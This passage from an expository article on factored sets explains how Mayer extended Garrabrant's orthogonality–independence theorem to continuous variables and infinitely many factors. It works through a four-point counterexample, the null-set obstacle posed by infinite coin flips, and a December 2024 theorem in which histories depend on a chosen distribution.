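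He preferred the third definition and conjectured that it could satisfy the semigraphoid axioms and composition, and that the other two could not. For conditional orthogonality, the third definition requires one grouping of the factors that works for every part of the condition, while the first allows a different grouping for each part.

None of the three definitions handles "all heads" and "all tails" as completeness requires. They depend only on which sequences exist, and both of these do, even though no product distribution assigns positive probability to both.

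### When every value has probability zero

Continuous variables cause a separate problem, even with only two factors. If Z is a temperature, each exact value usually has probability zero, so the product form of conditional independence holds for any X and Y because both sides are zero. Probability theory instead defines conditional probabilities for almost all values of Z, and we can change them arbitrarily on any set of values with total probability zero.

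With this definition, the original notion of a history fails. Let the factors be two independent numbers, u and v, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 4. Whenever u and v are both less than 1, define

u′ = 2 + u + v/2 and v′ = 2 + v + u/2.

Let Z be the partition that puts the four points (u, v), (u′, v), (u, v′) and (u′, v′) in one part and every remaining point in a part of its own. These four points include every combination of two first coordinates and two second coordinates, so either factor alone disintegrates the part they form. Within that part, the history of the first number contains only the first factor, and the history of the second number contains only the second factor. The two numbers are therefore orthogonal given Z by the 2021 definition.

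But they are dependent given Z. We find the conditional probabilities by taking a tiny region around (u, v) and comparing its area with the areas of the regions that the other three points cover as (u, v) moves through the tiny region.

| Point | Relative area | Probability given Z |
|---|---|---|
| (u, v) | 1 | 4/15 |
| (u′, v) | 1 | 4/15 |
| (u, v′) | 1 | 4/15 |
| (u′, v′) | 3/4 | 3/15 |

The last area is smaller because both coordinates change at once, and the determinant of that map is 1 − 1/4. Given Z, each number takes the larger of its two values with probability 7/15. If the numbers were independent given Z, both would take their larger values with probability 49/225, or about 0.218, but the probability in the table is 0.2. So orthogonality no longer implies independence, and the definition of a history has to change.

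### The theorem for finitely many factors

In a series of posts, Mayer gave a counterexample for measurable spaces and then developed a new definition of history that is well defined on them. A measurable space is a set with a collection of the events that can have probabilities. In his version, disintegration is a condition on probabilities that requires the factors in the history to be independent of all the others given Z. The history can depend on the value of Z, as in the finite case.

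In the four-point example, the first factor fails this test because u and v are dependent given Z. The history of each number given Z therefore contains both factors within a group of four, so the two numbers are not orthogonal.

The condition should hold for every product distribution, but Mayer found that it is enough to check one. The four points show why. Suppose u and v have some other positive densities f and g. The four weights become

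- f(u)g(v) for (u, v),
- f(u′)g(v) for (u′, v),
- f(u)g(v′) for (u, v′),
- ¾ · f(u′)g(v′) for (u′, v′).

If we multiply the first weight by the last and divide by the product of the other two, the densities cancel and leave 3/4. Independence would require this ratio to be 1, so u and v are dependent given Z whatever densities we choose.

Using this definition, Mayer proved that on any measurable space with finitely many factors, two events are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in all product distributions. The theorem holds up to null sets (events of probability zero), and the product distributions it covers all have the same null sets. It requires no further assumptions about the space.

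Mayer used the same two steps as in the finite proof he contributed to the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues. He showed that a history consists of the factors that can affect a conditional probability, then deduced orthogonality from independence in all product distributions. But the finite proof uses the probabilities of single outcomes, which can all be zero in a continuous space.

This settles the finite-dimensional conjecture for continuous conditions too, although Mayer's histories are defined using a distribution, rather than purely combinatorially as Garrabrant had in mind. Mayer also derived a more explicit form for the conditional probabilities, and expected this to lead to a criterion that does not involve probabilities.

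### Why infinitely many factors are harder

With finitely many factors, two product distributions have the same null sets whenever they have the same null sets on each factor. This fails for infinitely many factors. For example, an infinite sequence of independent flips could use fair coins or coins that land heads with probability 1/3. Each flip can land heads or tails under both distributions. But by the law of large numbers, the long-run share of heads is 1/2 with probability 1 under the first distribution and with probability 0 under the second. An event that is null under one distribution may therefore be almost certain under the other.

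Mayer called this the main obstacle to defining infinite histories. To find the smallest set of factors, he needed to intersect many sets while ignoring null events, but there was no single collection of null events. The easiest solution was to allow only variables with finite histories. This would exclude "all heads" and "all tails", but it would also exclude continuous time, which was one of Garrabrant's reasons for studying infinite factored sets.

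### The theorem of December 2024

In his paper of December 2024 on structural independence, Mayer avoided the obstacle by choosing a distribution at the start. Let P be a distribution under which the factors are independent. There may be infinitely many factors, and X, Y and Z may be any variables that are functions of them. The theorem concerns every distribution that keeps the factors independent and gives probability zero to every event that is null under P. X and Y are independent given Z in all of these distributions if and only if

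H(X | Z) ∩ H(Y | Z) = ∅ with probability 1 under P.

Here H(X | Z), the history of X given Z, is a random index set, which assigns a set of factors to each outcome. In the earlier example with three bits, where X copies T or U depending on R, H(X | R) is {T} for outcomes with R = 0 and {U} for outcomes with R = 1. In the finite case, we can find these sets one part of Z at a time. When Z is continuous, a single part has probability zero, so Mayer defines the whole assignment at once and disregards its values on null events.

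Mayer also needed to describe the values of the factors in a random set. He calls this collection of values a random family. In the example, it consists of the value of T for some outcomes and the value of U for others. He can then state that the factors in the history are independent of those outside it, even though the history depends on the outcome.

If S is finite and P gives every outcome positive probability, the only null event is the empty one. The theorem then covers all product distributions and reduces to the 2021 theorem.

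The coin flips are no longer a counterexample. Whichever P we choose, at least one of "all heads" and "all tails" has probability zero. The variable that records this event is constant with probability 1, so it is independent of itself in every distribution that the theorem covers. Its history is therefore disjoint from itself, and so empty. The history of Z, which records whether the number of heads is finite, is empty for the same reason.

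But a history now depends on P. If all the coins are fair, "all heads" has an empty history because its probability is zero. If flip n is heads with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, the history of "all heads" contains every flip, because the event has positive probability and depends on each one. In the finite theorem, we could compute histories from the factorization alone, but with infinitely many factors we also need to know which events have probability zero.

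Garrabrant was therefore right that the theorem fails for infinitely many factors if histories depend only on the factorization. His conjecture about the axioms is a separate question. Mayer's relation obeys the four semigraphoid axioms, since they hold in each distribution separately. This does not show whether Garrabrant's third definition obeys them, because that definition counts "all heads" and "all tails" as non-orthogonal and so differs from Mayer's relation for every choice of P.
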